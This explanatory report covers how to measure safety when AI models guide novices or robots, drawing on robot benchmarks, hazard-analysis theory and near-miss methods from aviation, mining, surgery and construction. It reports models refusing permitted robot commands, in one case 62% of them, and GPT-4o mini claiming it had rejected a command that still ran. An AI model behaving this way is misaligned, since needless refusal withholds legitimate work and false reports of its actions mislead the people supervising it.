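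On four hazardous tasks, instructions that stressed avoiding risk made all three tested models more likely to end in a safe state, but had mixed effects on how often they completed tasks safely. That rate rose from 19% to 47% for Qwen2-VL 7B but fell from 59% to 21% for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o left many more tasks unfinished.

On the tasks involving people, GPT-4o completed 88% safely when it could ask for help. Without that option, it completed just as many tasks overall (94%), but none safely. It could have stopped when it had no safe way to continue, but it usually didn't.

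Qwen2-VL 7B's safe completions on the electrical tasks rose from 16% to 37% when it had the option to ask for help, even though it never asked. The study does not establish why. GPT-4o sometimes asked repeatedly without solving its problem. In the fruit task, it made 168 requests in 88 runs, and 80 of those runs ended with the fruit cut safely.

In the simulation, requests for help always went to someone who knew what to do, but if a novice is supervising the robot, they go to someone who may not.

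Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) looked closely at excessive caution in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, though they did not test requests for help. They gave four smaller models written safety rules for a humanoid robot and then 100 commands per session, with made-up sensor readings. The rules included stopping if a person came within half a metre and moving at no more than 30% of full speed if a person was within one metre.

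Over five sessions with the full conversation in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them four times, GPT-4o mini 19 times and a small model running on a local computer 156 times. But when a person was between half a metre and a metre away, the models refused to move instead of slowing down about 14 to 20 times per session on average. In a later simulation, a larger local model broke no rules but refused 62% of its commands.

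One of GPT-4o mini's errors would have been especially hard for a novice to catch. It received a command to move the robot forward at 50% speed while a person was 0.6 metres away. It replied that it had rejected the command, but the robot still moved at 50% speed.

The models were also slow. The three commercial ones typically took four to six seconds to handle a command, and a robot walking at one metre per second would cover four to six metres in that time. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary software enforce limits on distance, speed and battery level. They would leave the AI model to judge things that are hard to express as a number, such as whether to hand someone a tool blade-first. They have not yet tested the models on such judgements.

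### When an engineer starts from the AI's list

In most of these tests the AI model worked alone, but safety engineers have begun using models to draft hazard analyses, which the engineers then check. These analyses set out what could go wrong with a system and how serious it would be. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that an early study by Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's answers. Those answers could still be partly wrong, and the figure does not show how many hazards the model missed.

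Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, worries mainly about those omissions. A person who reads the AI's analysis first may think less widely than they would have alone, and so fail to find what the AI missed. He calls this narrowing the "competence shadow". For example, a model trained on general writing about robots might list mechanical failures and collisions as hazards of a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An engineer who starts from that list may never consider how a person with dementia would react to the robot.

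Siddique proposes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative value, which is the share of the engineer's ability to find further hazards that remains.

| Mechanism | How it works | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The AI's categories make hazards outside them harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | Checking the listed hazards uses up time for finding others | 0.3 |
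| Confidence asymmetry | Engineers doubt and drop hazards that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft came quickly | 0.6 |

He multiplies the four values and gets about 0.10. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone would then find only about 9% of those that the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% by itself, the two together find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68%, which is less than the engineer would find alone.

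The result depends on how the person and the AI divide the work. Siddique compares four arrangements using the same two abilities.

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone, for comparison | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then somebody combines their lists | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI handles formatting and paperwork | 84% |
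| Engineer does the analysis, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

When the AI drafts first, its help does no harm only if the AI is good enough to make up for the shadow. Let *a* be the share of hazards the AI finds, *h* the share the engineer would find alone, and *s* the share of the engineer's ability that remains. The pair must find at least as much as the engineer alone:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h* ≥ *h*, which gives *a* ≥ *h*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sh*)

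With *h* at 0.85 and *s* at 0.10, the AI has to find about 84% of the hazards, almost as many as the engineer. The paper gives a threshold of 0.74, but its formula does not produce that value.

Nobody has tested this theory as a whole. Siddique states that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Experiments support some parts of the theory, showing that people over-rely on automated advice and that a first estimate pulls later ones towards it. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. None of this work shows that the four effects multiply, or that the arrangements rank in the order the table suggests.

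The ranking also depends on assumptions that differ between rows. The 88% for separate work assumes three engineers, while the other rows assume one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%. The 90% for the last arrangement assumes the engineer has as much time as before. If managers cut that time by 40%, as Siddique assumes they do when the AI drafts first, the figure falls to 67%. On these numbers, protecting the engineer's time matters as much as the order in which the engineer and the AI work.

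The theory is about experts, and its advice changes for novices. If a novice would find only 20% of the hazards alone, and Siddique's other values stay the same, the novice would end up with 66% of them if the AI drafted first, but only 45% if the novice went first and the AI then looked for gaps. The AI would need to find only 18% of the hazards to avoid making things worse. An imperfect list is much better than none because a novice has little ability for the shadow to suppress.

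But the novice would then find only about 2% of the hazards the AI missed. The formula also assumes that the reviewer keeps every real hazard on the AI's list, and it does not penalise false ones. Neither suits a novice using a list like GPT-5.2's, in which more than half the items were ones the experts had not marked.

### Who writes the question

Experts prepared the questions in all of these tests. In the laboratory scenes, the instructions included direct questions about hazards and explicit safety rules. When Sun and colleagues removed the rules, the two models they checked did substantially worse on safety. A novice is unlikely to know such rules or include them in a prompt.

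The best result in the simulated kitchens, 92.5%, came from a model that was given a full written description of the scene and asked directly about danger. A novice is more likely to send a photograph and ask how to finish the job. In the test closest to that, the same model worked on a task from pictures alone and dealt with 33.1% of the hazards, even with an example of removing a hazard in its instructions.

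A novice who does describe the situation may leave out an important detail, as people did with their symptoms in the Oxford trial. Siddique points out that the same unexpected movement of a robot's arm could be minor in a supervised factory but critical in the home of somebody with dementia. A model cannot determine which rating applies without information about where the robot is. None of these tests measured how often a model's replies included a question about missing details.

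## Counting near-misses, unsafe configurations and silent errors

Tests of AI models show which hazards a model can recognise, but not how often the people using it come close to an accident. In software, researchers have graded finished code on security separately from whether it ran. The public experiments in which novices did physical work with an AI model's help mostly recorded whether the novices finished and how long they took.

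| | Project Fetch (robot dogs) | Los Alamos pilot | Eight-week laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Day reached | Yes |
| Mistakes | A few, as anecdotes | Described, not counted | Wrong DNA, AI arm only |
| Near-misses | One, as an anecdote | No count published | No count published |
| Hazard awareness | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

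Aviation, surgery, mining and construction have counted errors and near-misses for decades, so the gaps are not due to a lack of methods. Researchers in those fields have argued at length about how useful the counts are.

### Near-misses that people report themselves

The best-known collection of near-misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of incidents they saw or took part in. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and is not allowed to tell the FAA who filed a report.

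People also have an incentive to report their own mistakes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone who broke a rule by accident avoids a fine or suspension if they file a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or people with another violation in the past five years.

The system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and if it describes a continuing hazard, they can alert someone able to fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for pavement in use.

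The reports are good for finding hazards like this but cannot show how common they are. Calculating a rate requires a count of events and a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights, but the reports cover an unknown share of events. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023, which could mean that flying became more dangerous, that there were more flights, or that people became more willing to report. The yearly total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

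The FAA advises against using the reports to work out trends. Some people have never heard of the system, and others file only when an incident seems serious or when they want protection from a penalty. The accounts may also be wrong. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. NASA states in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify what people send in. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concludes that voluntary reports cannot support statistically valid measures of safety, because the people who report are not a random sample.

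A reporting scheme for novices would also capture only the near-misses they recognise. If an AI model made its users more aware of danger, they might file more reports while having fewer accidents. Voluntary reports miss silent errors almost by definition, and they reveal an unsafe configuration only if somebody notices it.

Machines can do some of the reporting instead. Several airlines collect data from the flight recorders of all their suitably equipped aircraft, so they know both which events occurred and how many flights there were. But as the National Research Council points out, a recorder does not reveal what the pilot was trying to do. Similarly, a robot's log could show that the robot walked five metres towards a table, but not whether anyone had considered the table.

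NASA also surveyed pilots instead of waiting for them to come forward. A National Academies committee found enough faults in the project to recommend against using the published data to estimate rates or trends. A survey removes the problem of who volunteers, but its designers still have to test the questions and check early answers for errors.

### From small accidents to large ones

Serious accidents are often too rare to compare, so it would help if we could count near-misses instead. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. If this ratio were fixed, a safety officer could estimate the number of major injuries by dividing the number of incidents without injury by 300.

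Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Heinrich's files no longer exist, so nobody can check his original figures. The article also reports that Fred Manuele, a critic of the theory, found that Heinrich had revised the ratio between editions of his book without explanation. James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers union, complained that the ratio had misled companies into thinking that if they worked on minor incidents, "major incidents will go away".

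Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea using data from 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They examined whether each additional incident at a mine in one year changed the odds of a death there the next year. The table gives the change as an odds ratio, where 1.10 means 10% higher odds.

| Incident at the mine | Number | Odds ratio for a death next year | Same, adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
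|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable incident without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The unadjusted figures partly reflect mine size, because mines where people work more hours have more incidents of every kind. After the adjustment, an incident without injury still raised the odds of a death, but by only 2%. The estimates in the two middle rows no longer differed from no effect.

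The incident counts do not form Heinrich's triangle either. Mines recorded far fewer incidents without injury than injuries that cost working days, probably because the law required them to report only certain harmless incidents, such as roof falls and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes. The ratio of small accidents to large ones therefore depends on which incidents are recorded. The expected pattern was clearer when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total days lost. After adjustment for hours, the odds of a death in the next year were 2.69 times as high at mines that had lost more than 100 days as at mines that had lost none. Mines that had lost 16 days or fewer did not differ from those that had lost none.

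The more basic dispute is whether minor injuries and deaths have the same causes. If the same carelessness leads to both cut fingers and deaths, preventing the cuts should also prevent some of the deaths. Yorio and Moore cite some studies that found common causes and others that found different ones. In aviation, the National Research Council found no incident measure that had been shown to predict fatal accidents.

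Researchers cannot estimate poisonings in a dangerous laboratory study by multiplying the spills in a harmless study of novices working with AI by a standard factor. A near-miss is most informative about accidents that would happen in the same way. The robot dog's nearly reaching the table is evidence of a collision risk, but it is little evidence of the risk of a battery fire.

### Watching for errors that nobody notices

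Observational clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA) is a way to count surgical errors without relying on people to report their own. Analysts divide an operation into steps, watch an unedited video of it and write down every technical error. They call an error consequential if it does harm or forces the surgeon to correct something, and inconsequential if it does neither but could have done harm in slightly different circumstances. Inconsequential errors are therefore near-misses.

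The method can also catch a silent error when someone makes it, if the error is visible on the video. Because the analysts know how many steps or movements they watched, they have a measure of exposure as well as a count of events.

*Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* (Tang and Cuschieri, 2020) reviewed 26 studies that used this method or its forerunner. In one of the largest, analysts watched 26 surgeons remove 200 gallbladders by keyhole surgery. They recorded 38,062 movements and 2,242 errors, about 11 errors per operation or one for every 17 movements. Counting only deaths and complications would have given far fewer events and no information about how they happened.

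The error counts appear to measure something that matters to patients. Trainees generally made about twice as many errors as specialists. In 20 operations for rectal cancer, those with more errors also tended to have more blood loss (a correlation of 0.61), and the number of errors was related to the quality of the tissue removed (0.52). Both correlations are imprecise because there were so few operations.

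Agreement between the analysts in the gallbladder study was 85%. How good that is depends on how the researchers calculated it, because two people can often agree by chance when errors are rare. Suppose two observers each mark a random 10% of steps as errors. They will agree on about 82% of the steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), nearly always because neither marked an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this hypothetical example, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

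Agreement on error totals can also mislead because two reviewers could each count eight errors but have different errors in mind. *The application of objective clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA)*, a small study of people practising robotic surgery, reports a correlation of 0.93 between two reviewers' error scores on 11 performances. The reviewers evidently ranked the performances almost identically, but to find out which mistakes novices make, they would have to agree on the individual errors.

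Different teams of observers may not count the same things. In *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study of 106 gallbladder operations in Mexico, observers found 705 errors in 3,180 steps. Between 97% and 99% were errors of procedure, mostly steps that the surgeon repeated or added, and clumsy or forceful movements were rare. In a study of cataract surgery that Tang and Cuschieri include, two thirds of the errors were in how the surgeon carried out the movement. The operations are different, but such a large contrast suggests that the observers also applied different standards. A beginner in a biology laboratory who repeats a step to be safe would have more errors under the standard used in the Mexican study.

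Surgeons have used the method to compare novices with and without help. According to Tang and Cuschieri, 24 trainees made fewer errors in gallbladder operations when they worked through a checklist. Their median error score was 1.51 with the checklist and 3.84 without it, and their score for consequential errors was 0.20 against 0.45. This aid was a checklist rather than an AI model, but trials of AI on physical tasks lack this kind of comparison, which shows whether an aid made people's work safer as well as whether they finished.

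The main obstacle is labour, because somebody with the right training has to watch every minute of video. Tang and Cuschieri blame this for the small number of studies in more than 20 years, and they hope that AI will eventually analyse the recordings. The analysts also need to know the correct steps in advance, which is harder when beginners choose their own route. And a camera cannot show that a tube contains the wrong DNA, as some tubes did in the eight-week laboratory trial.

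People may behave differently when they know somebody is watching. If both arms of a trial have the same cameras, the comparison is still fair, but error rates will probably be lower than in a kitchen or garage with no camera. The cameras could also hide a real difference between the arms if they made nearly everyone careful enough to avoid the mistakes that AI would otherwise have encouraged or prevented.

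### Inspecting the finished setup

An unsafe configuration remains after the work is finished, so an expert can inspect it without having watched the work. The expert checks it against a checklist or a published standard and notes which protections are missing. For a repaired heater, that would include testing whether the thermal cut-out still opens. Inspection catches a silent error only if the error left a trace that the checklist covers, and it can't detect near-misses that left no trace.

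Construction has a recent measure of this kind, the high-energy control assessment. An inspector watches a crew at work and lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, such as a suspended load or a fall from more than four feet. The score is the share of these hazards that have a direct control, meaning a safeguard that targets the source of energy and still works if somebody makes a mistake. A guard rail or a locked-off power supply counts, but a warning sign does not. A thermal cut-out on a heater fits the definition well because it protects the room even if the owner forgets a coat on top.

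*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the score predicts injuries. Trained employees of 31 utility and construction companies in North America made the inspections over three months. On average, about half of the high-energy hazards had a direct control, and company averages ranged from 17% to 92%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 3% fewer serious and fatal injuries over the following four months, after adjusting for hours worked. The model's estimated rate per 1,000 full-time workers is about 0.5 such injuries a year at a score of 50% and fewer than 0.15 at 90%.

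This is better evidence than most inspection checklists have, but it is still a correlation among companies that volunteered. A company that installs guard rails probably does other things well too. The researchers also used a 15-item checklist to score the safety briefings that crews hold before a job, and companies whose briefings scored higher had more serious injuries afterwards. Bayona and colleagues suggest that those companies may report injuries more fully. That is plausible, but differences in reporting could then also have affected the result they wanted.

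The inspectors did not always agree on what was unsafe. When a researcher and an employee independently scored the same task, their scores correlated at 0.68 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The team could measure agreement on hazard controls at 11 companies and classed it as substantial at ten. But for at least six of the 11, the confidence interval extended below zero, so the inspectors there may have agreed no better than chance. The researchers then dropped companies with poor agreement on either measure, so the published link with injuries comes from companies where inspectors used the method consistently.

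Disagreement among experts makes a count less precise, but it need not favour either arm of a trial if the inspectors do not know who had AI. Requiring two inspectors to agree, as Deng and colleagues did in their audit of vibe-coded apps, reduces false alarms but also drops some real faults that only one person spotted. Hazards that none of the experts thought to list are a more serious problem.

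The choice of threshold also affects which hazards are counted. Even at top speed, the robot dog would have only about 188 joules of kinetic energy, an eighth of the construction measure's threshold. An inspector who applied that threshold in the warehouse would have recorded no hazard, though the robot could have knocked somebody over.

### Asking people what they have noticed

Errors and missing protections are indirect evidence of whether a person is aware of a hazard. Someone may leave out a protection because they do not know about it or because they decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Researchers can ask them why they left it out.

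The most studied way of asking is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the American engineer Mica Endsley developed for simulations. The researcher freezes the simulation without warning and asks questions with right and wrong answers. Some questions test what the person has noticed, some test whether they understand what it means, and others test whether they can predict what will happen next. For someone driving a robot, the questions might be where the nearest table is, whether the robot has room to stop, and where it will be in five seconds. The team whose robot nearly hit the table might have answered the first question correctly and the last one incorrectly.

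Experts write the questions after working out what a person needs to know to reach each goal. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* describes the use of such questions in a randomised trial of training for intensive care teams. The researchers stopped one simulated emergency after about five minutes to ask 13 questions and stopped a later one twice to ask 26 in total.

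*Measuring Situation Awareness* draws on 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies and identifies 38 ways of measuring what people are aware of. Methods that ask questions during the task, especially SAGAT, had the strongest evidence that they measure what they are meant to, but they also drew the most criticism for being hard to use. Researchers can freeze a simulator to ask questions, but *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that interruptions are a problem in real traffic. They would be equally awkward for someone holding a hot pan or a live sample.

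A bigger objection in a study of novices is that participants learn from the questions. Someone who has just been asked where the nearest table is will look for tables from then on. Those who had not noticed the table will learn the most, so any difference between the arms is likely to shrink after the first pause. The first set of answers is therefore the most trustworthy, and accidents after it are weaker evidence about how people behave without questions.

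Eye tracking can measure situation awareness without a prompt. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* cites a study in which where people looked predicted their SAGAT scores. But a person can look at a table without realizing that the robot will reach it.

### Tests of spotting hazards

The best evidence that a test of hazard awareness can predict accidents comes from driving. The test shows films of real traffic from the driver's seat. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* describes a version in which people watched 30 clips and clicked on any road user who was about to force them to brake or change course. The score is the average time they took to click.

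*Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety* reports that people who respond slowly on hazard perception tests have more crashes, both in the years before the test and in studies that follow them afterwards. The follow-up studies are more convincing, because a past crash could itself have changed how someone watches the road. Slow responders also brake hard more often in everyday driving. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test* cites an estimate that adding such a test to the UK driving licence reduced some types of crash.

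Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, explain that reaction times may not separate new drivers from experienced ones in developing countries, where everyone meets hazards often. Their test instead uses a film that goes black just before a hazard develops, and the viewer has to say what happens next. This depends less on reaction speed and more on recognizing signs of danger, which is closer to how an electrician spots a fault from a scorched plug.

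Similar tests exist for building sites. Bayona and colleagues asked employees to find the high-energy hazards in six pictures of construction tasks, and let only those who came within two hazards of the answer key inspect real work. The test shows whether an inspector is competent, but the study did not test whether workers who do well on such pictures have fewer accidents.

In all these tests, people are told that there is a hazard to find. Like the debugging quiz in the Trio trial, the tests measure whether someone can spot danger when looking for it, but a novice following a chatbot's instructions may not be looking. The link between driving tests and crashes suggests that drivers who are better at spotting hazards when told to look are also better at noticing them unprompted, but nobody has shown this for people repairing heaters or programming robots.

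### Reporting harm, including none

Medical researchers also long measured harms less carefully than benefits. Their main reporting checklist, CONSORT, had only one item on harms in 2001. According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, CONSORT's editors added an extension on harms in 2004, after evidence that trial reports covered harms poorly and gave far more space to benefits.

Under the 2022 version of the extension, researchers should state what they wanted to learn about harms as well as benefits, and define in advance which harms they will count and how and when they will look for them. They should also report how they detected unexpected harms, which statistical methods they used, and whether the people assessing harm knew who had received the treatment.

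*Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adverse events from adverse reactions, which would be useful in studies of AI. An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens to a participant, whatever the cause, and an adverse reaction is an event that somebody has attributed to the treatment. Anthropic attributed the robot dog's near-miss to a human arithmetic error, which may be correct, but a trial that followed CONSORT would still count the event in the AI arm. Comparing the totals in the two arms would then show whether AI made such events more common, without anyone having to assign blame case by case.

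Many trials do not fully meet the checklist. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* examined 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery and found that only 14 had properly defined both benefit and harm outcomes in advance. In *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, eight trials met a median of 50% of the harm items, and none met more than 70%. The eight-week laboratory trial is therefore not unusual in lacking a count of accidents.

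Even a report of no accidents needs careful reading. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that if nothing happens to *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. As an illustration, suppose that none of the 77 people in that trial's AI arm had an accident. If each person's chance of one is *p*, the probability that all 77 escape is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.8%, and the shortcut gives almost the same answer:

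3 / 77 ≈ 0.039, or about 4%

Even if none of 77 people had an accident, the true accident rate could therefore be as high as one in 26. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people without an accident. Such a limit would apply only to similar people under similar conditions, including safety officers in the room.

If neither arm of the trial had an accident, accident counts could not show which arm was safer. Near-misses and missing protections are worth counting because they are common enough to compare, even though the evidence from mines shows that they do not reliably predict the worst accidents.

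### Safety in proposals for better uplift trials

Recent proposals for better uplift trials mainly address whether results are credible, but several of their points also matter for safety outcomes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers explain how they decided who counts as a novice and what size of effect their study could detect. It also warns that incentives can change participants' performance dramatically. A bonus for finishing first would give participants a reason to skip checks. Because people at home have no such incentive, the trial would overstate how careless they are there.

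*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to list plausible failures before they start, and to collect data on how an AI model's output changes what people do. It focuses on human performance but warns against outcomes that cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier. Task completion can be such an outcome, as with the heaters that got warm.

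The same paper gives researchers a template sentence with blanks for the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the outcome, they have to write either "working heaters" or "heaters with a working cut-out", so readers are not left to assume that a working heater also has a working cut-out.

The proposals disagree about sample size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* puts description ahead of statistical power. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a significance threshold of 0.005, which would require about 70% more participants than the customary 0.05 at the same 80% power.

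A strict threshold for declaring an effect protects against announcing a benefit that does not exist, but it also makes a real danger easier to overlook. A non-inferiority test like the one in *Lost at C* avoids this by reversing the burden of proof, so a trial that is too small fails to show safety instead of appearing to confirm it.
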